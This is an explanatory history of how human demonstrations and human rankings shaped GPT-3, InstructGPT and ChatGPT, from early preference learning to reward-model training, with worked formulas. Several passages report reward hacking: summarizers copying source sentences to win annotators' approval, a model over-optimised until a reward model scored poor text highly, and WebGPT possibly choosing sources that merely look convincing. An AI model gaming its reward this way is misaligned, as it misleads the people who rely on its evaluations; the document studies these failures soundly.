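# Human-written answers and human feedback in the making of ChatGPT

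## 2020: GPT-3 could answer questions but often did not

ChatGPT is a chatbot released in November 2022 by OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its replies to users' questions and requests come from a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI trained the model in two stages. In the first, which was by far the larger, the model learned to predict text from the internet and books. In the second, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to judge which of several machine-written answers was best, then trained the model further on the results. Some OpenAI staff have credited the second stage, more than the underlying model, with making ChatGPT usable. Judging that claim requires some idea of what a model was like without the second stage. The best-documented example is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 and began offering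 to outside customers a month later.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of existing text, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that this probability goes up slightly. Over a whole text, training pushes up the sum

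log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one token in view of everything before it. To write something new, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, so the same beginning can lead to quite different texts on different runs.

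Researchers call this first stage pretraining, and they call a model with no further training a base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. About 60 percent of the training mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 22 percent from a second collection of web pages. Books and the English Wikipedia made up the rest.

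This procedure doesn't reward the model for helping anyone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) contrast "predicting the next token on a webpage" with following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", and call the first objective misaligned because it differs from the second. Questions on the web often have answers under them, but other continuations are common too. After "What is the capital of Peru?", the next line may well be "Lima", or it may be the second question on a geography worksheet, four lettered options, or an advertisement for flights. A good predictor has to spread its probability over all of these, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It will therefore sometimes produce the worksheet, which is a good prediction but doesn't help a user who wanted the answer.

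### Prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning

The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. The model can infer the kind of document only from the prompt, so small changes to it can greatly change the output.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions without giving it any source to look up the answers. They varied how many solved examples of the task came before the real question, but kept the model's parameters fixed. A prompt with several solved examples is called a few-shot prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

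| Question set | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, few-shot prompt | T5-11B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

The last column represents fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a pretrained model to a task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and does change its parameters. T5-11B, a smaller model from Google, had been fine-tuned for these question sets. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to see how well one model could do without a new dataset for every task.

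The score on WebQuestions nearly tripled with worked examples. These were other questions with their answers, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data, and that the examples let it adapt. If so, the low score in the first column was partly due to unfamiliar form rather than a lack of knowledge.

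Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it ends after one more word, so an ordinary language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones first, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. With only one solved exercise it fell to 72.5 percent, perhaps because one example is too little to establish a pattern. The ability to use the examples grew with model size, and the smallest model they trained did much worse with them than without them.

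### What GPT-3 wrote instead of answers

OpenAI's customers did not usually have dozens of solved examples to show GPT-3, and it could fail to answer a plain request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows its response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to continue the pattern as if this were "text on a random webpage". A page that contains one such request probably contains a list of them. The Axios article says that GPT-3 explained those theories to the child, but it explained none of them. The version Leike gave to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment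 Problem"*, is closer to the printed output.

Ouyang and colleagues printed a larger set of examples, with GPT-3's outputs beside those of InstructGPT, the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI later trained on human-written answers and human rankings. One prompt shows a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose r things out of n, and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 wrote four options lettered A to D, each beginning "to store the value of", and stopped without choosing one. It had continued the question as an item in a multiple-choice test, where the answer isn't usually printed below the options.

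That example has become a stock illustration of what base models get wrong, and it needs the note that Ouyang and colleagues attached to it: GPT-3 did answer the question about 50 percent of the time. The explanation is presumably the random element in picking tokens. Once a text opens with "A.", a quiz is by far the likeliest thing to follow; if it opens with "The list C", an explanation is. Half the time, then, the same model with the same prompt did roughly what the user wanted. (InstructGPT's answer, for what it's worth, wasn't quite correct either.)

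Many of the other misses also make sense once one imagines the page they might have come from:

- A request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog brought three more story assignments in French.
- A definition of "serendipity", with an instruction to use the word in a sentence, brought three further definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as in a vocabulary exercise.
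- A recipe for stuffed zucchini, under the instruction to make a shopping list from it, brought the next step of the recipe: bake uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes.
- A question about how to steal from a grocery store brought a list of other questions, one of them about getting away with murder.
- A request for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" in the chest brought something that opened with the word "ANSWER" and soon turned into a web article, complete with a statement of "the goal of this article" and subheadings.

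GPT-3 did better when the prompt looked like a document with an answer in it. Given a news story on the death of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers. The first was wrong judged against the contractor's answer, because GPT-3 named the chief justice instead of the Supreme Court. The second reproduced Ginsburg's last statement exactly, while InstructGPT garbled its meaning. Another prompt contained code for finding prime numbers and a request to describe it, and ended with the word "Description:". GPT-3 described the code but later made a mistake about what a square-root function does.

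These samples show the kinds of things GPT-3 did, but give very little evidence of how often it did them. Ouyang and colleagues say that they picked the prompts for the code question and the French story to illustrate particular behaviors, though they did not pick among the outputs. The prompts for the vocabulary exercise, the recipe, the anxiety question and the Ginsburg story are among five they chose from fifteen to show a range of tasks. They give a stronger warning about two other samples, in which GPT-3 praised the taste of socks eaten after meditation and described a pumpkin as a strong magnet. These do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, they write, because nobody had prompted it into a "question answering" mode. The same caution applies to their other bare prompts and to the moon landing example.

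### An assistant made from a few lines of text

Users had to set up such a mode for themselves. On June 11, 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API through which other companies' software could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. The launch was a private beta, free for two months and open only to "qualified customers", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, but OpenAI soon counted tens of thousands of applications. The launch announcement by OpenAI (2020) describes a "text in, text out" service that returns a completion "attempting to match the pattern you gave it", and which users could "program" by showing it a few examples.

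So users learned to write the beginning of a text that GPT-3 would complete with what they wanted. The writer Gwern, in *GPT-3*, an early collection of experiments with the model, described this as writing prompts "to teach GPT-3 what one wants". In Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), a tutorial for programmers, Miguel Grinberg tried to get more placeholder names like programmers' "foo". Typing "foo" and starting a new line did not work, but typing "var: foo" and then "var:" on the next line did, because the second line was now visibly an incomplete copy of the first. Ouyang and colleagues include a more elaborate prompt for getting a summary in their list of typical GPT-3 prompts. The user writes that a second grader asked what a passage means, pastes in the passage, and then begins a sentence saying "I rephrased it for him in plain terms", so that the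 summary naturally comes next.

Conversation worked in the same way. One prompt on that list begins with a description of "a conversation with an AI assistant" that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". In a short invented exchange, a human then asks who is there, and the AI replies that OpenAI created it and offers help. The user's real message comes next, for instance about feeling down, followed by the label "AI:" with nothing after it. The most likely continuation of this document is a helpful, friendly reply.

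Grinberg built a working chatbot from even less, an invented two-line greeting. His program added each new message to the transcript and sent the full transcript to GPT-3 every time. It also needed a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the output as soon as it appears. He used the label for the human's turn, because GPT-3 would otherwise continue the transcript by writing the user's next line as well.

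In the summer of 2020, a base model could already play the assistant with no change to its parameters. It could play other characters just as readily. Another prompt on the list introduces Steven, who likes Netflix and hasn't left home in two weeks. The sample conversation that Grinberg prints is short and mostly sensible, but in it GPT-3 offers to "upload a programming course", which the program had no means of doing.

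Prompting GPT-3 well took skill, even inside OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so two of them held a contest to find the best text to put before a user's request. Each spent an hour testing ideas on GPT-3 and submitted two candidates. The winning text made a clear difference to how people rated GPT-3's outputs.

John Schulman, who cofounded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT, recalled in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the base models were "hard to prompt". They "basically do autocomplete", so a user had to write a very good prompt with some examples. His colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model that would answer a question when someone just wrote one, "instead of giving you more questions or something". By then users had apparently adapted to this. Ouyang and colleagues report that when OpenAI looked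 for plainly worded instructions to start training on, it found that people did not often send them to GPT-3, so it had to pay contractors to write some.

Software can automatically put a few lines about a friendly assistant in front of every message, as Grinberg's did, without the user having to see them. OpenAI chose to retrain the model instead. In January 2022, OpenAI wrote that one way to think of the retraining was that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pretraining. Researchers later tested how well a base model can perform with only a well-chosen prompt. If GPT-3 could already answer questions, and sometimes did so with no help, what did the contractors' answers and rankings change so that the model now answered a bare question by default?

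## 2017–2021: first experiments with human judgments and written examples

To retrain GPT-3, OpenAI combined learning from people's preferences with imitating their examples. The two techniques had separate histories, and researchers had worked on both for other purposes before anyone used them to get plain answers from a language model. The work on preferences began with simulated robots.

### Comparing clips of robots and games

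In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, used human judgment instead of a rule. A person watched two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, a judgment called a comparison. A second program, now usually called a reward model, learned to give scores that predicted these choices, and the first program trained with those scores as its reward.

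The reward model made the method practical, because the program needed far more practice than people could watch. People judged less than 1 percent of it. Most of them were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. In eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, training with 5,500 comparisons per game gave uneven results. In the driving game Enduro, training on human judgments worked better than training on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm, because the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one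 game cost about $36 in labor, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of their own time. A reward rule for a backflip would have been hard to write, and a backflip would have been hard to demonstrate with that body, but the person giving feedback only had to recognize a good one. This remained the main argument for comparisons when researchers later applied the method to text.

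Two other findings affected later projects. People were more consistent when they compared two clips than when they scored each one. They also had to keep making comparisons during training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

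### Annotators who rewarded copying

Two years later OpenAI researchers tried the method on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used annotators (people paid to write, rank or label text) supplied by the company Scale AI. The annotators read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four possible continuations.

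In the first tasks, GPT-2 had to continue passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. After it was retrained on 5,000 human comparisons per style, annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Using four times as many comparisons made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks took little data because a pretrained model needs very few labeled examples to learn to tell positive text from negative. If so, the comparisons mostly trained the model to use styles it could already produce.

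An accident showed how strongly the judgments could steer the model. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and of a penalty that normally kept the model's text close to ordinary language. The output stayed fluent, but training now rewarded whatever annotators liked least. Because annotators were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

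Summaries went less well, although this was not clear from the scores at first. The team trained GPT-2 with 60,000 comparisons to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and separately to summarize Reddit posts. Annotators then preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84 percent of the articles and 96 percent of the posts. These results were implausibly good for a model of that size, and Ziegler and colleagues called them "worrisome". The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98 percent of the time on news and 71 percent on Reddit. It copied selectively, skipping greetings such as "hi" at the start of a post, but annotators slightly preferred the simpler method of copying the first three sentences of every text.

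The instructions partly explain why annotators preferred copied text. They told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and found that 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the counts were 19 and 8, because it paraphrased and often mixed up names. But accuracy can't explain why annotators also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators took a shortcut by mainly checking for copying, which is quick because they can see at a glance whether a sentence comes from the source.

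The researchers missed this while it was happening. New comparisons flowed into training continuously, so by the time Scale identified a careless annotator, the model might already have learned from that person's choices. Agreement was also low. Two researchers picked the same summary or continuation out of four about 60 percent of the time, but a researcher and an annotator did so only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picks. The model had learned, as it was trained to, what these annotators chose under these conditions.

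### Closer work with the annotators

The follow-up project, with several of the same researchers, was largely an attempt to fix this. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them before training, and kept in close contact with the annotators. They hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, so the annotators had less reason to rush. New annotators went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, they could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or in video calls. Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which revealed ambiguities that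 someone who already knew the story would miss. The team dismissed the weakest performers.

On a set of comparisons that many researchers had also judged, annotators now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because annotators chose between only two summaries this time and would agree 50 percent of the time by chance.

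Stiennon and colleagues also re-examined why annotators preferred copied news summaries. Their own, better-trained annotators still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers checked 20 cases where this preference was strong and found good reasons for it. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, probably because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, where Ziegler's annotators had chosen the first three sentences over the human summary 97 percent of the time, the new annotators rated such copying poorly. The earlier preference for copying was therefore partly a shortcut and partly a fair judgment of bad reference summaries.

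The project trained models on Reddit posts, following the steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected human comparisons of summaries, eventually 64,832, trained a reward model on them, and used it to improve the first model through reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method reached about 70 percent, or 65 percent after correcting for its longer summaries. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries.

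As the researchers optimized a summarization model more strongly against an early version of the reward model, its summaries improved for a while and then got worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference. The reward model had been trained on only a narrow range of summaries, and with enough optimization the summarization model produced text that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

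These results are weaker evidence for comparisons over written examples than the gap between 61 and 43 percent suggests. The larger model had imitated whatever Reddit users typed under their posts, while the comparisons took trained and supervised annotators thousands of hours. A fair test would have had those annotators spend the same hours writing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have been prohibitively expensive.

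### Demonstrating how to search the web

In 2021 OpenAI paid people to produce examples for *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built a text-only web browser so that GPT-3 could answer questions by looking things up. At each step the model received a description of the current state, including the question and the visible part of a page, and had to reply with one command to search for some words, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

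GPT-3 couldn't do this from pretraining alone because it hadn't learned the commands. Contractors answered questions in an easier-to-use version of the browser with buttons, and software recorded each click as the matching command for the model. These records are called demonstrations, which are human-made examples of what a model should produce. Training a model to reproduce them is called supervised fine-tuning. It works the same way as pretraining, except that the text to predict is the person's commands and answer.

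The team collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and then 21,548 comparisons between the model's answers, which took about 10 minutes each. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Fifty-six contractors did the work, ten hired through Upwork and the rest through Surge AI, a labeling company. Five of the contractors produced about half of the data. Most of the 56 had a university degree.

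Judging whether a long answer is true can take hours of research. The quotations were meant to avoid this by letting annotators decide only whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge. This made judgments easier and more consistent, but Nakano and colleagues warn that it also rewards a model for choosing sources that annotators will find convincing, even if those sources don't reflect the evidence fairly.

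The best version used the comparisons without reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56 percent of the time. A new group of contractors, shown the answers without citations, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. Answers picked this way beat those from the same model trained only on demonstrations 68 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning beat that baseline 58 percent of the time, and using both methods added little.

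Nakano and colleagues take the 56 percent as a sign that comparisons were essential, because a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them, though they add that it might if it makes fewer slips. Much of the advantage they first saw for reinforcement learning disappeared once they had tuned the imitation stage carefully, so a poorly tuned imitation stage can make reinforcement learning look more useful than it is. The demonstrations were still needed to teach the model to issue valid commands, because otherwise it would have produced nothing for annotators to compare.

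WebGPT took one question and gave one answer. John Schulman, one of the project's four leaders, later told Dwarkesh Patel that answering questions naturally leads to a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model should ask what they mean when a question is ambiguous. After the first version of WebGPT, it seemed clear to him that the next one should be a chat assistant.

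### Chatbots built for talk

Google had already built programs that could hold a conversation, but with a different aim. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, presented Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It learned only to predict the next token of a reply. Because its training text consisted of people answering one another, it didn't have GPT-3's problem of continuing a message as if it were the start of a worksheet.

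The team used human judgments only to evaluate the finished model, Meena. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love tennis, but a specific reply would have to be about tennis. The second question was necessary because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time. Averaged over the two criteria, Meena scored 79 percent, people scored 86 percent, and the best of the other chatbots the team tested scored 56 percent.

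A reply could earn full marks on this scale without doing anything for the user. Google's later chatbot LaMDA was rated on a broader set of qualities. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether a language model can be conscious, the labels for LaMDA's outputs covered sense, specificity, interest, safety and how well a reply was grounded in outside knowledge, which LaMDA could look up with a set of tools. These are mostly the qualities of a good conversation partner, and none of them directly measures whether users got what they asked for, such as a shopping list.

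### Academic datasets turned into instructions

Other researchers at Google took the pretrained model behind LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and trained it to perform tasks rather than hold conversations. Hiring people to write thousands of examples would have been expensive, but the field's test collections already contained plenty, such as sentences with translations or reviews marked as positive or negative. These examples lacked instructions, so Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 datasets. The templates turned a sentence and its French translation, for example, into an instruction to translate followed by the correct response. The researchers named the resulting model FLAN.

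To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested the model on groups left out of its training. A FLAN model tested on translation, for instance, had never trained on translation requests. With the best template for each dataset and no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When the researchers trained the model on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name before each input, it did much worse on new kinds of tasks.

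However, training on instructions barely helped with tasks that already looked like ordinary text prediction, such as finishing a sentence. It also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

About 40 researchers at universities and companies collaborated on a similar model, T0. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), they put out an open call for templates, and 36 contributors wrote most or all of the resulting 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template turned a pair of statements into a question about whether the second is true if the first is. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family on part of the collection. On 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of tasks T0 hadn't trained on, it matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times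 larger. Training on more templates per dataset also made T0 less sensitive to how someone phrased a request, which had been one of the main difficulties with GPT-3.

FLAN and T0 showed that a model could learn to follow a bare instruction without newly written answers or human rankings. However, their training data covered tasks that academics had found convenient to score, so many of the answers were a label, a name or a single sentence. The data included few examples of other things users might want, such as advice or stories.

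### A long prompt trained into the model

The easiest alternative was to keep prompting, as GPT-3's users did. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how effective prompting could be. They worked at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded that year, and their models had up to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. When they put this text before a user's message, the model continued in the same character. It also often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything.

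A prompt of that length takes up space and computing power every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they named context distillation. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves would have had a different effect. A model that sees the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list just becomes more likely to write lists of numbers. To keep the effect of a prompt, they ran the original model with the conversations in front of a wide range of other text, recorded its probabilities for each next token, and trained a copy to give the same probabilities without the conversations. In symbols, the training reduced

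D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X the other text, p₀ the original model and p the copy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two agree.

Crowd workers in the United States then chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply. They preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled copy only about 53 percent of the time, so distillation had kept most of the prompt's effect. The test was not very sensitive, since the same workers saw little difference between models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also did not include a model without a prompt, because such a model would probably not have kept to the conversation format.

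This was a general conversational assistant, the kind of product Schulman had in mind, and two people had written all of its examples. Askell and colleagues still expected the approach to reach its limits. They argued that a prompt gets a model to imitate a helpful character, and that the character may imply it can book a flight when the model cannot, much as Grinberg's chatbot had offered to upload a course.

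They therefore also compared imitation with learning from preferences, by testing how well models trained each way could pick the better of two texts. Training on preferences gave much better results when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and its lead tended to grow with model size. It made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests.

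## 2021–2022: how InstructGPT was trained

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the same steps it had used for its summarization models, but applied them to almost anything a customer might type. According to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an account of a talk by the researcher Long Ouyang, the group had studied the method before GPT-3 became a product. Around the launch of the API, a team member suggested building something easier to use. Early experiments with reinforcement learning looked promising, so the team put more effort into it.

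### Instructions for a model that did not exist yet

Since GPT-3's users rarely sent it plain instructions, the training had to begin with prompts from annotators. Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

- Plain prompts could be about anything, as long as the tasks varied.
- Few-shot prompts consisted of an instruction with several inputs and the right response to each.
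- User-based prompts followed the plans of prospective customers, who had described their intended uses when they applied for access to the API. One annotator turned these descriptions into vague tasks that no longer identified the applicant, and others wrote prompts to match.

OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for such prompts. In January 2021 it released the first InstructGPT as a beta version in the API. Because this model accepted plain instructions, customers began sending them, and OpenAI collected these instructions for later rounds of training.

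The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models by hand. Customers who switched to an InstructGPT model there saw a notice each time that OpenAI might train future models on their prompts. The researchers left out requests from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get. They also dropped near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and removed personal details from the training prompts. They put each customer's prompts entirely into training or entirely into testing, so a good test result could not come from training on the same customer's requests.

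About 46 percent of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12 percent were general questions, 11 percent asked for ideas and 8 percent were conversations. Question answering and classification, which are common in the academic data behind FLAN and T0, made up only about 18 percent of the prompts. To illustrate the prompts without exposing anyone, the researchers wrote imitations, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career or a story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

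The researchers divided the training prompts into three sets, one for each step of the recipe:

| Training step | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Total | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| 3. Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

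In the step where annotators wrote demonstrations, 89 percent of the training prompts came from the annotators themselves, although OpenAI's announcement described them as "prompts submitted to our API". Customers' requests mattered far more in the two later steps.

The annotators also thought up fewer than 12,725 separate tasks. An annotator might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and add five tweets, each labeled "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers could turn this into five training examples, each showing the model four of the labeled tweets and leaving it to label the other one. They do not report how many different instructions they started from, but such examples seem to have been common, judging by the lengths of prompts and demonstrations. The median annotator-written prompt was 324 tokens long, and the median demonstration for these prompts was only 18.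 For customers' prompts, the medians were 67 and 39.

Multiplying the number of demonstrations by their average length gives about 620,000 tokens, including those the researchers set aside for checking. That is probably less text than *War and Peace*, and GPT-3 had trained on nearly half a million times as much.

### Step 1: imitating the demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, the quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, its usual form is

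loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

This is the sum from pretraining with a minus sign in front, taken only over the tokens of the answer, with the prompt as context. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?" and the demonstration is the single token "Lima". If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 5 percent because it expects another quiz question, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 90 percent, the loss falls to about 0.1. Because probabilities must add up to one, the combined probability of all other continuations, including another quiz question, falls from 95 to 10 percent.

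The formula is the same for good and bad demonstrations. One of the demonstrations that Ouyang and colleagues printed identifies a good and a bad trend in a news article on unemployment. It says jobless claims rose "from 860,000 to 870,000", but the article gives the first figure as 866,000. Training on this answer would raise the probability of the wrong number along with the rest of the answer.

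The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, it began to overfit. It kept improving on the demonstrations it trained on, but its loss rose on others that had been kept out of training. Training would normally stop at that point, but further passes raised both people's ratings of the model's answers and the scores the reward model gave those answers.

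A likely explanation is that the loss measures how much probability the model gives to the annotator's exact wording, which is narrower than quality. For the request to use "serendipity" in a sentence, the annotator wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." A model could write an excellent sentence of its own and still give this one almost no probability. As training goes on, a model tends to give more probability to its own phrasing, which increases its loss whenever an annotator phrased things differently, even though a person reading the answer doesn't mind the difference.

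The researchers therefore used the reward model's scores, not the loss, to choose which version of the fine-tuned model to keep. As a result, the model that represents demonstrations alone in later comparisons was trained only on demonstrations, but human rankings of answers helped to select it. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to pick the winner of their contest for the best GPT-3 prompt.

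### Step 2: turning rankings into scores

In the next step, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Most of the answers came from models that had been through step 1, and some came from models that had already been through step 3, since OpenAI could repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness at this stage, so the scores that follow mainly reflect helpfulness.

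Ranking several answers at once saves labor. A ranking of K answers contains

K × (K − 1) / 2

comparisons, because it settles which answer is better in every possible pair. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts thus produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which annotators were free to declare and the researchers discarded.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. In GPT-3, that layer converts the model's internal calculations into a probability for every possible next token. In the reward model, the new layer outputs one number, r(x, y), which is the score of answer y to prompt x. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT models of every size. One with 175 billion might have predicted the rankings somewhat better, but its training was less stable and step 3 would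 have needed much more computing power.

A ranking doesn't say what score an answer deserves, so the training uses only differences between scores. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the predicted preference is 50 percent. If a scores one point higher than b, it is about 73 percent, and with a lead of three points it is about 95 percent. The loss for one prompt is then

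loss = −(average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

where a is always the answer that the annotator ranked higher.

Suppose an annotator ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and an unfinished reward model scores them 2, 0, 1 and −1. It has B and C the wrong way round. The six pairs contribute as follows:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Score gap | Predicted preference for the first | Loss |
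|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| A | C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A | D | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B | C | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| B | D | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| C | D | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The average is 0.37, and the one pair in the wrong order accounts for more than half of it. The next adjustment will mostly raise B's score and lower C's. If B scored 1 and C scored 0, the average would fall to 0.21.

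At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect training on the same text eight times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant that the model had to read each answer only once. They still stopped after one pass, because further passes clearly made the model's predictions on new rankings worse. Further passes had helped with the demonstrations, but there the researchers were judging success by human ratings and not by the loss.

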